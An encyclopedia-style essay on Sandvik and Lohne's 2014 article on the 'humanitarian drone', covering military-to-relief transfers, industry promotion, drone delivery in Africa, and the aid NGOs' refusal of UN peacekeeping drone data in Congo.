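# Sandvik and Lohne on the Humanitarian Drone

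## What the article means by a humanitarian drone

A drone, or unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV), is an aircraft with no pilot on board. Armed forces developed drones and remain their best-known users, but since the late 2000s relief agencies, peacekeepers and manufacturers have flown them, or proposed to fly them, to map disaster damage, look for survivors and carry supplies. "Humanitarian drone" loosely means a drone that does such work, or that someone presents as doing it. In *The Rise of the Humanitarian Drone*, Sandvik and Lohne (2014) made an early attempt to define the term by asking what happens when drones move from the battlefield into relief work.

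Kristin Bergtora Sandvik and Kjersti Lohne both worked at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). Sandvik, a legal scholar with a Harvard doctorate, directed the Norwegian Centre for Humanitarian Studies from 2012 to 2016 (PRIO, *Kristin Bergtora Sandvik*). Lohne, a criminologist, was then writing a doctoral thesis on human rights organisations in international criminal justice. They first presented the argument at a conference in November 2012, in *Technology Transfers from the Military to the Humanitarian Field*, which had "the Rise of the Humanitarian Drone" as its subtitle. In April 2013, at NUPI's Oslo seminar *Disaster Drones*, Lohne presented an inventory of hardware moving from military to humanitarian use. She sorted it into surveillance, weaponised and cargo-carrying drones, the categories the article kept. In May 2013, in *Relief and Disaster Drones*, Sandvik turned to commercial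 motives and asked how aid agencies could use the technology without "giving further legitimacy" to an industry looking for civilian customers. The article appeared in *Millennium: Journal of International Studies*, volume 43, number 1, pages 145–164.

The account below draws on the article's published abstract and on passages that Patrick Meier quoted in iRevolutions' *The Rise of the Humanitarian Drone*, a June 2014 blog post. Sandvik and Lohne's other writings are used as background and cited separately by author and date, since what Sandvik thought in 2016 may not match what she and Lohne argued in 2014. Meier was a sympathetic reader who promoted small drones through the Humanitarian UAV Network, and Sandvik sat on its advisory board.

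The phrase "humanitarian drone" jarred at the time partly because of the aircraft's reputation. Most people who had heard of drones had also heard of targeted killing, the American programme of strikes on suspected militants in places such as Pakistan and Yemen. A PRIO workshop text from about 2013 describes a global debate still focused on that campaign, and deep public scepticism towards both civil and military drones.

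The other circumstance was that aid agencies work by the humanitarian principles: humanity (relieve suffering wherever it occurs), impartiality (help according to need alone), neutrality (take no side in the fighting) and independence (keep clear of other people's political and military aims). These are moral commitments, but an unarmed organisation also relies on them to get through checkpoints, where armed men have to believe that it does not work for the enemy. Some years later, in The Cipher Brief's *The whimper not bang of humanitarian drones*, Sandvik argued that armed groups and people in need must see aid workers as neutral. An aircraft that resembles one that fired missiles last year puts that perception at risk, even if it carries only a camera.

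Sandvik and Lohne asked what the aid world takes on when it adopts the drone. Their abstract refers to "actual and anticipated transfers" of drones from the battlespace to the "humanitarian emergency zone". In *African Drone Stories*, Sandvik (2015) described this zone as the place where international organisations, donors, troop-contributing states and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) work alongside and across the local state to administer a permanent condition of crisis. Outsiders already hold a good deal of power there, and the drone gives them a new way to see and reach the people they deal with.

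According to Meier, Sandvik and Lohne assume that technologies change the balance of institutional power, and that drones, though "relatively primitive" in 2014, will improve and spread until NGOs, as well as states and intergovernmental bodies, fly them. The forecast about NGOs is important because if charities fly drones, aid workers themselves become the people who watch from above. If only air forces flew them over disasters, the subject would be the military's role in relief, which is an old topic.

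Sandvik and Lohne then discuss the supposed benefits of war technology and the military thinking that may come with it, in particular surgical precision (the claim that drones can strike a target and spare what surrounds it), targeting logic (deciding where to act by picking out people or places from the air) and the ambiguous role of distance. Next they consider the consequences for aid, including the promise of global justice and better delivery. They end with what they call the most difficult aspect of the subject, the "humanitarian weapon", an armed drone that its defenders justify as a protector of civilians. According to Meier, they follow two kinds of discussion throughout, one about the technical and logistical jobs that drones might do and one about their ethical use.

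Sandvik and Lohne complained that a fixation on weaponised drones leads people to overlook the "transformative potential" of humanitarian ones. But they also called the humanitarian drone "still an immature concept, forming around an immature technology", and thought it unclear whether using it in aid would be cost-effective, ethical or even feasible.

The assumption about power needs a theory of how a machine can change who holds it. The fullest statement of that theory came two years later in *Drones for Good* (Sandvik, Jumbert and Lohne, 2016), written with Maria Gabrielsen Jumbert, a colleague at PRIO. They describe two common approaches. Determinists locate the promise or danger in the drone itself, a view shared by critics who treat the aircraft as the essence of what is wrong with targeted killing and enthusiasts who call it a game-changer. Social constructivists hold that the issues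 arise from politics, law and ethics, and that the drone expresses existing power relations. Sandvik and colleagues seek a position between the two. Politics, professional habits and money shape what engineers build, which then makes particular political and military projects possible, though nobody can predict the outcome from the design.

A determinist would say that a surveillance drone an air force bought for a war keeps its military character when it is later flown over a flood. A strict constructivist would say that the drone's new rules of use determine what it is. On the middle view, the rules matter, but a drone that can watch a district all day makes such surveillance easy, and institutions tend to organise themselves around what they can easily do. This view seems the most plausible of the three, but it is also the hardest to refute because it can explain almost any result. If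 relief drones turn out harmless, its defenders can credit the institutions, and if the drones turn out harmful, they can blame the military origins. The view can be tested only when someone specifies which habits should carry over with which hardware.

### Three transfers from war to relief

A "war dividend" is a civilian benefit that people credit to technology developed for war. The phrase is presumably an ironic reference to the "peace dividend", the money a state saves when it stops preparing to fight. Sandvik and Lohne see the humanitarian drone as a war dividend that comes from transferring surveillance, cargo and armed drones to humanitarian use. They don't name specific models in the abstract, but there are clear candidates.

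The obvious example for surveillance is the RQ-4 Global Hawk, a very large high-altitude aircraft that Northrop Grumman builds for the United States Air Force. The day after a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck Haiti on 12 January 2010, a squadron in California launched a Global Hawk with radar, optical and infrared sensors, according to Johnson in *Beale officials send Global Hawk to aid in Haiti earthquake relief efforts*. The Air Force had meant to send the aircraft to Afghanistan, Snyderman reported in *Global Hawk photographs damage to help relief efforts*. Flights of 14 and 16 hours on successive days were to yield about 2,000 images of some 1,000 "targets", with priority for airstrips, bridges and ports. Analysts would compare the pictures with images from the previous June to identify the damage. The pictures were detailed enough to decide, without waiting for a ground team, whether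 to use an airfield.

After Typhoon Haiyan hit the Philippines in November 2013, the Air Force flew three more sorties from Guam. Northrop Grumman (2014) reports 282 wide-area images from the first sortie and about 1,000 planned images in all. These went to American and Philippine authorities to help them assess damage and check roads and airports. According to a U.S. Air Force caption, one picture shows distress messages that people had made on rooftops and roads.

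The aircraft seem useful, although the evidence comes from their operator and manufacturer, and neither cites a relief convoy that changed its route because of an image. The word "transfer" is more doubtful, because the aircraft and their crews stayed military in Haiti and the Philippines. They were lent to relief work for a few days and then went back to war. An officer of the squadron told Johnson that it was normally busy with "wartime efforts 24/7", and that the change was nice. Northrop Grumman could nonetheless advertise the relief work, and it lists these missions in a single record with the California wildfires of 2007, the Fukushima nuclear disaster of 2011 and the battlefields of Iraq, Afghanistan and Libya.

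The cargo transfer had not got even that far. Its main example is the K-MAX, a helicopter that Kaman Aerospace designed to lift heavy loads on a sling and that Lockheed Martin converted to fly without a pilot. Boling (2011), in *Unmanned helicopter makes first delivery for Marines in Afghanistan*, describes its first delivery in a combat zone, on 17 December 2011. In an hour and a half, it flew three pallets of food and other stores, about 3,500 pounds, from Camp Dwyer to an outpost called Payne, replacing a road convoy. The Marines had planned a six-month assessment, but the deployment lasted nearly three years. In that time, according to Lockheed Martin (2014), the K-MAX lifted more than 4.5 million pounds of cargo.

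In 2015 Sandvik called the K-MAX the only known example of a cargo drone in long-term operation. She also listed the people whose lives its supporters could say it saved: helicopter pilots, soldiers at the outposts, people who would have driven the dangerous roads and, more abstractly, those who benefited from nation-building in Afghanistan and security in the United States. It probably did save lives, mostly on one side of a war. Extending that claim to food for civilians requires an analogy, which depends on someone actually delivering the food. When the helicopter came home in July 2014, Lockheed Martin spoke of "future military and civil missions". Five years later, AIN's *Marines Reactivating Unmanned Kaman K-Max Helicopters* (2019) reported that Kaman still described humanitarian relief as a future application and that the Marine Corps was the customer bringing the unmanned K-MAX back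 into use. Van Steenbergen's *Drones accelerate and improve humanitarian aid delivery during disasters* (2026) concluded that cargo drones complement trucks, aeroplanes and helicopters in relief work but do not replace them.

The K-MAX also complicates the idea that technology moves from military to civilian use. American regulators certified the piloted version in 1994, and companies used it for work such as logging. An unmanned version was later used in war and then offered for relief work.

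The transfer of armed drones differs from the others because only the description of the drone changes. A surveillance drone that photographs a bridge for a relief agency is being put to a new use, at least briefly, but an armed drone that someone calls humanitarian is still used to find people and kill some of them. The workshop text from PRIO traces how this relabeling could happen. Promoters credit a military technology with humanitarian functions, then come to treat features of the machine itself, such as the absence of a pilot and the precise release of munitions, as humanitarian. By that logic drone pilots become humanitarian workers, and armed drones become "humanitarian technology" fit for interventions under the responsibility to protect, the doctrine that outside states may act when a government fails to shield its people from mass atrocity. Sandvik and Jumbert (2016), in *The Good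 Drone*, likewise suggest that the story of the beneficial drone has passed back into talk about drone warfare, as a way to make war "more human". If they are right, relief work gets some of its hardware from war and also improves war's reputation.

### Rival definitions and four cases

For Sandvik and Lohne, the humanitarian drone is a broad category, united by where the machines come from and the claims people make for them. Meier, writing on iRevolutions, thought it was not broad enough. He objected that Sandvik and Lohne leave out small drones, which he thought were already being used cost-effectively and ethically. The objection can't be quite right as he puts it, since he himself quotes them on the "techie humanitarians" who develop small drones for search and rescue and for crisis mapping. But it has some merit, because a concept based on transfers from the battlespace does not easily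 include drones that did not come from it.

A narrower definition, from 2016, leaves out the question of origin. It covers only unarmed drones flown by an organisation (or, possibly, a state) that actively and consistently pursues the humanitarian ends of saving lives, relieving suffering and protecting human dignity. The "good drone" in Sandvik's later work with Jumbert is a broader category than either definition. It includes any drone that someone presents as beneficial, whether in aid, peacekeeping, border control, policing or wildlife protection. Sandvik and colleagues point out that "good" may mean no more than cheap, efficient or precise. They also note that once a drone has saved lives at one task, people call similar tasks humanitarian too.

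The Global Hawk over the Philippines shows how far apart these definitions are. For Sandvik and Lohne, a military surveillance drone on a relief mission is a central example, and it is also a good drone by any reading. It almost certainly fails the narrow definition, even though it was unarmed and plainly on a relief mission, because that definition requires consistent pursuit of humanitarian ends, and the United States Air Force does not meet that requirement. The requirement matches how neutrality works on the ground, where people judge an aircraft by what its owner does all year, though it may seem harsh to exclude three useful flights.

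In March 2014 a Swiss charity, Drone Adventures, mapped damage from Typhoon Haiyan with the eBee, a foam aircraft that weighs 1.6 pounds, flies for about 40 minutes and is made by a company that robotics researchers founded in Lausanne. This is a model case for the narrow definition and fits Sandvik and Lohne's forecast that NGOs would become operators, but it does not fit the war dividend. If the military origin of its satellite navigation were enough to make the eBee a war dividend, a relief worker's phone would be one too, and the term would no longer distinguish anything. Sandvik and Lohne seem to have recognised this. In *Drones for Good* they and Jumbert describe Haiyan as the "breakthrough" for small, handheld drones in humanitarian work, and they list the technology industry and hobbyists alongside military manufacturers as makers of drones.

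A harder case from the same work involves a surveillance drone belonging to MONUSCO, the UN peacekeeping mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In 2014 the drone spotted a vessel capsizing on Lake Kivu, and peacekeepers went to help. The rescue was humanitarian, but the operator had a mandate to "neutralize" armed groups, so the narrow definition excludes the drone even on the day of the rescue. Sandvik and colleagues don't classify it as a humanitarian drone either. Their typology has a separate category for peacekeeping, and they treat the rescue as a story that mission officials liked to repeat. The drone would still count as humanitarian in the 2014 article's sense, because it is a military type of drone that its operators present as a means of saving lives. The definitions differ on whether a drone is humanitarian because of what it does, who operates it or how it is presented.

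In the last case, which is hypothetical, a state sends an armed drone to stop a massacre and succeeds. Under the narrow definition, the drone is not humanitarian, however many people it saves. This definition suits an aid coordinator who must decide whose aircraft to be seen with, because she needs a rule she can apply at once. It is less useful for studying politics, since governments and commentators do call such weapons humanitarian, and a researcher who excludes that usage by definition cannot explain what they gain by it. Sandvik and Lohne include the armed drone so that they can examine the claim that it is humanitarian without accepting it. As a result, they use "humanitarian drone" more for a kind of claim about aircraft than for a kind of aircraft, and nobody can assess the claim without knowing who is making it and what they stand to gain.

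## Who promoted the humanitarian drone, and how far it spread

When Sandvik and Lohne asked who gained from the label "humanitarian drone", they pointed first to military manufacturers. American defence budgets were shrinking, and companies that had sold drones to the armed forces urgently wanted other markets. To open those markets, they had to win over regulators and politicians, and few activities have a better reputation than disaster relief. Sandvik and Lohne argued that the industry therefore promoted the drone as a humanitarian technology, and that aid agencies risked becoming "an important co-constructor" of its "moral-economy narrative". Moral economy here means an effort to earn moral standing for a product by associating it with saving lives. An agency can contribute to that narrative without buying anything, for instance by hosting a trial or letting a manufacturer photograph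 its staff beside the aircraft.

The argument works better as an account of advertising than of sales. A Global Hawk cost about $123 million in the mid-2010s. In 2025, donors gave the entire United Nations Humanitarian Air Service $168.5 million to fly aid workers and light cargo in 22 countries, according to the World Food Programme's board paper *Update on the United Nations Humanitarian Air Service* (2026). Aid agencies could never have replaced the Pentagon as customers, but they could offer manufacturers respectability to use with buyers who had more money.

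### What the industry said about itself

The main trade body, the Association for Unmanned Vehicle Systems International (AUVSI), had more than four hundred members, most of them in defence and security, including General Atomics, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. Its president, Michael Toscano, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that he did not use the word "drone" because it "carries with it a hostile connotation". AUVSI preferred "unmanned vehicle systems".

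In a leaked presentation from June 2011, AUVSI claimed that the only changes to the drone sections of a House aviation bill had come at its request, with its suggestions "often taken word-for-word". It also predicted that the civil market could overtake the defence market once drones had more access to airspace, and said that future wars involving the United States and its allies could increase or reduce growth. The claim about the bill may be exaggerated, since a lobby group has reason to overstate its own influence. The lines that critics quote concern airspace. They show that the industry wanted civilian customers and lobbied legislators to get them, but not that it used relief work to do so.

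Better evidence for that comes from Britain. Sandvik quotes advice, reported by the Guardian in 2012, from a separate lobby group, the Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Systems Association. The group recommended that drones flown in Britain carry humanitarian-related advertisements and bright paint to distance them from the ones in war zones, which is a clear example of the moral economy. Northrop Grumman's brochure on Typhoon Haiyan, with its line that "help arrived from 60,000 feet above", is similar. Madiha Tahir, a journalist working in Pakistan, objected that this sort of publicity produces "historical amnesia" about the Global Hawk and builds public support for a technology whose biggest buyer is the military.

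The word "humanitarian" suits this purpose because it is flattering and vague. Sandvik and Jumbert (2015), in *Les drones humanitaires*, describe it as a strategic label that suggests altruism and can mean quite different things. They ask what drones can do for humanitarianism and what humanitarianism is doing for drones.

Even people who favoured drones came to accept part of this history. In *Drones in Humanitarian Action*, a 2016 guide for aid agencies from the Swiss Foundation for Mine Action (FSD), Soesilo, Meier and colleagues write that humanitarian drone use emerged from the industry's interest in "acquiring legitimacy and moral capital", though attention had since moved to what drones could do for aid. This is not quite independent confirmation, because a companion survey report that Sandvik co-wrote contains nearly the same sentence, which may well be hers. But Meier put his name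 to the guide, and he had no obvious reason to concede the point.

### Africa as a testing ground

Manufacturers also needed places to fly their drones. Sandvik argued in 2015 that restrictions on civilian airspace and a deep cultural stigma held the technology back in the United States and Europe, where companies could not build up the flight hours they needed to improve it. Much of Africa had emptier skies, underfunded aviation authorities and little public debate about drones. It also had problems that made trial flights look like humanitarian aid. Sandvik argues that promoters presented drones and Africa as solutions to each other's problems, with drones bringing medicine and trade while Africa provided test sites and good publicity.

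In The Cipher Brief, Sandvik writes that people in the industry "freely admit" that doing good and testing products go together. The FSD guide, a much friendlier source, supports her claim. Soesilo and colleagues write there that young companies often lend their technology to aid organisations for free so that they can perfect prototypes in countries with more favourable rules, and that some seek the association to stand out from competitors. The guide advises agencies to set clear terms before they agree.

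Sandvik calls the accompanying rhetoric "drone utopianism", the belief that a machine can substitute for politics and solve problems such as insecurity, inequality and bad government. Her best examples concern roads. Andreas Raptopoulos, who founded the drone company Matternet, published an article headed "Forget roads". Jonathan Ledgard, director of the venture Afrotech, expected the first cargo drones to carry blood for dying children. He expected larger craft to follow, carrying 20 kilograms or more over several hundred kilometres, and thought that perhaps 40 percent of African trade might one day travel by drone. At 20 kilograms a flight, a drone would need a thousand flights to move what a lorry carrying 20 tonnes moves in one trip. The World Bank had already concluded that countries can rarely skip to advanced technology without more basic infrastructure, and that mobile phones were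 an exception.

During the Ebola epidemic that began in Guinea in late 2013, commentators made stranger proposals, such as using Global Hawks based in Niger to watch Liberia for crowded hospitals and sudden traffic, thermal cameras to pick out people with fevers, and small drones to drop medicine in remote places. A thermal camera cannot distinguish Ebola from any other fever, and there was no cure for drones to deliver. Timo Luege, who was not opposed to drones and later gave editorial advice on the FSD guide, thought a motorbike would be more efficient for any delivery he could think of within a drone's range. He also pointed out that the outbreak had become so serious because it was urban. One commentator asked why the Pentagon did not send the K-MAX, which was in storage. Sandvik treats this as another case of faith in military hardware, which is perhaps a little unfair, since the K-MAX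 had at least proved able to move freight.

Her account is persuasive about what outsiders said, but less so about how little African governments could do in response. Rwanda, which others accused of aiding the M23 rebels, at first opposed the UN's surveillance drones in neighbouring Congo, saying that it did not want Africa to become "a laboratory for foreign intelligence devices". In 2016 it let an American company, Zipline, start delivering blood to its hospitals by drone. Rwanda's motives for opposing the UN drones were probably mixed, but it objected to one foreign drone and hired another, so it had more choice than the image of a passive testing ground suggests.

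### Small drones and what they cost

Arms manufacturers promoted the humanitarian drone, and so did the "techie humanitarians" with their small drones, who had also "entered the race", as Sandvik and Lohne put it. Meier was one of them. The passage he quotes about them describes only their aims. If his complaint about the neglect of small drones meant that Sandvik and Lohne had described work already under way as something still to come, the record largely supports him.

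Small civilian drones had been used in disaster work for well over a decade by then. The American Red Cross traces their use to April 2000, when Japanese government researchers flew a Yamaha helicopter drone to study the eruption of Mount Usu, and to September 2005, when an American robotics centre used two small drones to look for survivors of Hurricane Katrina. Both uses came years before the Global Hawk flew over Haiti.

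In May 2012 the International Organization for Migration (IOM) needed to count people in crowded Haitian districts damaged by the 2010 earthquake. Its satellite pictures were out of date, and GPS was too imprecise to show census workers which building they were standing in front of. The IOM flew a small fixed-wing drone, made new base maps and matched buildings to their owners. Soesilo and colleagues put the cost of buying and maintaining the drone at about €23,000, not counting repairs, while a single good satellite image could cost up to €4,500. The drone therefore cost less than six images at that price, and the IOM needed new images of the city regularly. By April 2014 Médecins Sans Frontières was also testing a Matternet drone in Papua New Guinea to carry saliva samples from remote communities to tuberculosis laboratories.

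So Meier was right that small drones could be useful and affordable. It is harder to tell from such cases whether they were also being used ethically. The IOM said that residents were excited rather than hostile, but it was operating the drones itself. Meier also had a stake in the answer, through his work for the Humanitarian UAV Network and later as a co-founder of WeRobotics.

His objection also leaves much of the moral economy argument intact. Denise Soesilo, who managed the FSD project, recalled in Zoï Environment Network's *Drones in Humanitarian Action* (2026) that people knew drones only as military machines, and "the feeling was that we needed to prove something". The easiest way to do so, she said, was to show drones doing useful things for society, "especially for humanitarian action". Sandvik and Lohne said something very similar about arms manufacturers, but Soesilo was an aid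 specialist who believed in the technology.

The two groups of promoters differ most in what their drones cost. In the mid-2010s a Global Hawk cost roughly $15,000 an hour to fly and could stay up for 32 hours, so a flight of that length would cost about $480,000. An eBee, the mapping drone that Drone Adventures used, cost about $25,000, so the same money would buy 19 of them.

The ratio depends heavily on the assumptions. A 14-hour flight, like the first one over Haiti, would cost $210,000, about the price of eight eBees. At the 2012 rate of $32,000 an hour, a full-length flight would cost just over $1 million, about the price of 41. The comparison also sets the Global Hawk's running cost against the eBee's purchase price. It omits the $123 million for the Global Hawk and, for the eBee, the cost of pilots, licences, repairs, talks with local communities and turning photographs into maps.

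It also leaves out what each aircraft can do. A mapping drone covers up to 3 square kilometres a day, according to Soesilo and colleagues, so 19 of them with 19 crews might cover 57, enough for a town but not for the path of a typhoon. The eBee's pictures are much sharper than a satellite's, with a resolution of a few centimetres, and it can fly beneath cloud. But the Global Hawk arrived over Haiti within days, while Drone Adventures mapped the damage from Haiyan four months after the storm. The United States Air Force, not relief agencies, paid for the Global Hawk's flights. For most agencies the realistic alternative to an eBee is a satellite image, which can cost as little as €250 for 25 square kilometres if a recent one is in an archive.

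### Whether the rise happened

The FSD surveyed aid workers' views through an online questionnaire in English, French and Spanish, which ran from 15 November 2015 to 15 January 2016. Soesilo and Sandvik present the results in *Drones in Humanitarian Action*, the survey report that accompanied the guide. The 194 respondents worked in 61 countries, about half of them at NGOs. Sixty percent viewed humanitarian drones favourably, 22 percent unfavourably and 18 percent were neutral. Only 13 percent had used one in a humanitarian setting, and 51 percent had never used drones or even looked into them. Mapping attracted the most interest (89 percent) and delivery much less (36 percent).

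The FSD circulated the questionnaire through aid newsletters, UN groups, social media and Meier's Humanitarian UAV Network, so people already interested in drones were probably more likely to answer. Soesilo and Sandvik warn that the sample does not represent humanitarian opinion worldwide. They also found that respondents familiar with drones were more likely to favour them. Of the 51 who had used drones or looked into them, 43 (84 percent) were favourable, compared with 40 of the 82 (49 percent) who had not. Learning about drones may have changed minds, as some respondents said in follow-up interviews, but enthusiasts are also more likely to look into drones, and a single survey cannot separate the two effects.

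WeRobotics and Sandvik interpreted these numbers differently. WeRobotics' *Largest Survey Yet Confirms Aid Groups in Favor of Using UAVs* (2016) based its headline on the 60 percent, although the respondents were individuals, not aid groups. Sandvik emphasized the lack of experience. In The Cipher Brief she judged the rise of the humanitarian drone "more of a whimper than a bang". Most models were too expensive for aid agencies, the affordable ones could not fly for long, and cargo drones were far too weak to carry relief goods by the tonne. Sandvik's reading seems the better one for 2016, since approval from people who have never used a tool is weak evidence that anyone will adopt it.

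Ten years later, Soesilo thinks the technology no longer needs justification, according to Zoï Environment Network. That is roughly true for mapping. WFP counts more than 50 drone activities since 2017, from mapping to emergency response, with work in 15 countries and over 400 people trained. In February 2025 it gave Zambia's disaster agency three drones for mapping and damage assessment, paid for by the European Union, according to allAfrica's *WFP and the EU Empower Zambia's Disaster Response With Cutting-Edge Drone Technology*. These numbers are modest for an organisation that works in more than 120 countries, but the drones are now ordinary equipment that agencies hand over and teach people to use. Some of the training now takes place where the disasters happen. WeRobotics grew out of the scramble for information after Nepal's 2015 earthquake, according to Drone News Africa's *WeRobotics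 turns 10* (2026), and now runs a network of "Flying Labs" across the Global South. In Malawi, the African Drone and Data Academy trains young people from across the continent and reserves 60 percent of its scholarships for women.

In *The Promise and Perils of ‘Disaster Drones’*, Sandvik and Lohne (2013) placed relief drops "some way off in the future". WFP did not deliver cargo by drone until 12 February 2025, when it flew specialised food for malnourished children to a part of southeastern Madagascar that crewed aircraft could not properly serve. By the end of the year, WFP reports, its drones had moved a little over 1,100 kilograms there. The K-MAX had carried more than that on its first delivery in Afghanistan. The UN Humanitarian Air Service carried nearly 2,500 tonnes of cargo in 2025, so the WFP drones' share would be about 0.04 percent.

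Weight understates the value of food that would otherwise not have arrived, and capacity is growing. DroneXL (2026) reports drops of up to 160 kilograms each, so about seven full loads would match the total for 2025. In September 2026, during floods in Nepal, WFP's *Nepal floods* described cargo drones as "transforming" the agency's emergency operations. The figures so far make that claim premature, and the agency has its own reasons to make it. Its April 2025 story about Madagascar, published in allAfrica's *Flying Against Hunger*, quotes a mother amazed at "food and medicine falling from the sky" and then turns to a $206 million shortfall in the air service's budget. Sandvik and Lohne worried that aid agencies would lend their good name to drones, and by 2025 WFP was also using drones to appeal for money.

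Medical delivery has grown far more, mostly outside the aid agencies. Zipline had made 2.5 million deliveries by July 2026, according to Popa (2026), in *Zipline is launching healthcare drone delivery with Cleveland Clinic*. That total covers the whole company, including shopping flown to American homes, so it does not measure humanitarian work alone. Still, Zipline's African business is large. Onukwue (2026), in *Zipline inks Côte d’Ivoire deal to expand drone delivery*, reports an agreement to support health supplies for a third of Côte d’Ivoire's population. Charities and international funders also take part. Gavi's *Inside one of Africa’s most complex supply chains* includes drones among the ways the vaccine alliance reaches remote communities.

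Zipline's history closely follows Ledgard's forecast that drones would carry blood to African hospitals first and general commercial goods later. It also fits Sandvik's argument that companies would prove themselves in Africa and then sell elsewhere. But African governments were still signing contracts ten years later, which suggests that they were getting more than a role in a company's tests. Zipline also works for health ministries, mostly outside emergencies, so neither the war dividend nor the idea of an NGO with its own aircraft describes it very well.

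How much good humanitarian drones do is uncertain. *Revolutionizing Disaster Management*, a scoping review (a survey of what research exists on a subject), began with 1,075 records and kept 20 studies. It concludes that drones speed up deliveries and provide better information during crises. But 16 of the 20 studies concern natural disasters, so the evidence is thinnest for wars, where people on the ground have the most reason to ask whose aircraft is overhead. Sabbah reports that after a decade of use, humanitarians are still working out what it means to fly drones safely and ethically, so WFP has gathered more than 50 experts to draft common protocols.

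## What military thinking may bring into aid work

Sandvik and Lohne expected drones to join the "humanitarian governance apparatus", much as drones had already become a normal part of war. They suspected that drones would bring military habits of thought into aid work, in particular surgical precision, targeting logic and an ambiguous use of distance. Their abstract defines none of these, so the definitions below are reconstructions from what they and their colleagues wrote later, and much of the application to relief work is inference.

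### Precision, targeting and distance

Defenders of military drones credit them with surgical precision. They say that a drone crew sees the battlefield better than a fighter pilot does, so it can kill the intended person and spare people nearby. Sandvik and colleagues point out that this assumes the machine works as programmed, with almost no errors, and that promoters also praise drones' precision in farming and in search and rescue. In relief, precision would mean help that reaches exactly the right place with little waste.

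Drone images can give aid agencies precise information. Hurricane Sandy hit Haiti in late October 2012, and Gilman (2014) reports in *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Humanitarian Response*, a policy paper for the UN's aid coordination office, OCHA, that by 30 October the IOM had used drone images to count the collapsed and flooded houses in one district. But a precise picture can still lead to a wrong judgement, just as a missile can hit the right coordinates and kill the wrong man. A photograph can locate a roof to within a few centimetres without showing who lives under it, whether they have eaten or whether they left last week. The IOM seems to have understood this, since in the shantytowns of Port-au-Prince it counted tents from the air and also organised a door-to-door census.

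According to Ciara Bracken-Roche's 2018 review, Krasmann, a contributor to the collection that Sandvik and Jumbert edited, goes further and argues that the drone's precision in war is what makes it troublesome in humanitarian work. One reason may be that precision depends on having already chosen a target, while impartial aid has to begin by considering everyone who might be in need.

Targeting logic, the habit of choosing from the air where to act, is harder to define. The most useful clue is a criticism of armed drones that Sandvik and colleagues report, which is that the number of individuals drones can target, rather than an overall strategy, comes to determine the scope of military action. If aid agencies fell into the same habit, they would help the people they could see from above, such as crowds in the open or people in roofless houses, and miss an old woman sheltering in a cousin's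 back room.

*Supporting value sensitivity in the humanitarian use of drones* (Wang, Christen and colleagues, 2022) describes a workshop exercise that raises the same difficulty. After a typhoon, a team sends a small drone to inspect a damaged hospital that nobody can reach by road. On the way, the drone may pass over other people in distress, and the team must then decide whom to help first. Rescuers on foot make such choices too, but a drone can show its operators far more people than they can reach.

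The word "targeting" is weak evidence of military thinking. Aid agencies talked about targeting assistance long before they had drones, and someone Gilman quotes, who praised the flights after Typhoon Haiyan for more accurate "targeting of assistance", probably meant it in that older sense. A stronger example comes from conservation. In 2014 the ShadowView Foundation used drone images to guide rangers in South Africa's Kruger National Park, and a ranger killed a poacher in the firefight that followed. Sandvik and colleagues insist that monitoring animals and targeting poachers are morally different activities, even when the same aircraft does both. The case shows how easily one can turn into the other, although these rangers were already fighting armed poachers and most aid workers are not fighting anyone.

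In war, the distance drones provide lets a government use force without risking its soldiers. Distance has a similar appeal in relief work, because a drone can survey a flooded valley or a shelled road without endangering a driver. But aid workers who stay away also lose contact with the people they serve. Writing in The Cipher Brief, Sandvik reported that aid workers critical of drones feared a retreat to bunkers, with local staff left behind to carry on the work. Wang and colleagues describe a related fear, that relief will become a kind of virtual reality and that empathy will fade.

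The West African Ebola epidemic suggests how much personal contact matters in aid work. Manjo Lamin belonged to a disease surveillance team in Sierra Leone that looked for infected people in villages and brought them to hospital. At first the team wore protective suits, and villagers ran, hid and sometimes attacked them. Lamin and his colleagues then began to arrive in ordinary clothes and stayed a little way back from the sick. This was more dangerous for the team, but it kept patients from hiding and infecting their families. The proposals to watch for Ebola with military drones therefore look potentially harmful as well as impractical. An aircraft circling a village might have driven people indoors with their sick relatives, moving the risk from aid workers to villagers. This was never tested, but the villagers' reaction to the suits makes it a reasonable guess.

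How much a drone distances its operators from the people on the ground depends partly on its range. Gilman saw the short range of small models as an advantage, because it forces operators to travel to the place they want to map and deal with the people there. In the Philippines, the charities Medair and Drone Adventures gave printed copies of their aerial maps to the villages they had surveyed. Distance is a much bigger problem with an aircraft that can work 250 kilometres from its base, like those the United Nations sent to Congo.

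### MONUSCO's offer and the NGOs' refusal

In 2012 the M23 rebels captured Goma, the main city of North Kivu in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. MONUSCO, the UN peacekeeping mission there, was severely criticised as ineffectual. Requests for drones in the region went back to 2008, according to Privacy International's *United Nations' drones*, but the Security Council effectively authorised them only in January 2013. Two months later it also gave the mission a Force Intervention Brigade to fight armed groups.

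The mission chose the Falco, a surveillance drone made by the Italian company Selex ES. M23 announced the end of its rebellion at about the time the drone was ready, so it was never used in the fighting against the rebels, whose victory had been a major reason for acquiring it. In December the head of UN peacekeeping, Hervé Ladsous, launched the drone in Goma and called it "a first in the history of the United Nations", UN News reported in *UN launches unmanned surveillance aircraft to better protect civilians* (2013).

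The Falco was unarmed, carried ordinary and infrared cameras and could fly for about 12 hours. Gilman thought the arrangement for using it was new. The mission leased the aircraft and its technicians and placed them under its civilian head instead of the military commander, so that civilian and military staff could ask for flights on equal terms. It also offered the drones' services to aid agencies.

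Officials used the Lake Kivu rescue to illustrate the humanitarian side. It is a good story, but also about the easiest case possible. Anyone can see from the air that people in the water need help, the help they need is obvious, and no armed group loses anything if they get it. Hunger, cholera and fear of a nearby militia are much harder to photograph from the air.

Thirteen international NGOs turned the offer down in July 2014, giving their reasons in the North Kivu Chef de Mission forum's *Joint INGO position on humanitarian use of UAVs*. MONUSCO was a party to the conflict because it was carrying out operations with the Congolese army against armed groups. If images from a relief flight informed an attack, the agencies that had asked for the flight would have helped one side, in breach of neutrality. The mission scheduled flights by military priorities, so the images would not necessarily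 cover the areas in greatest need. Agencies that relied on them could end up distributing aid according to those priorities, which would compromise impartiality. The NGOs also held to the principle of independence, which requires aid to stay separate from military and political objectives. They therefore opposed any flight that gathered information for both humanitarian and military purposes, and asked UN aid agencies not to "piggy-back" on military flights.

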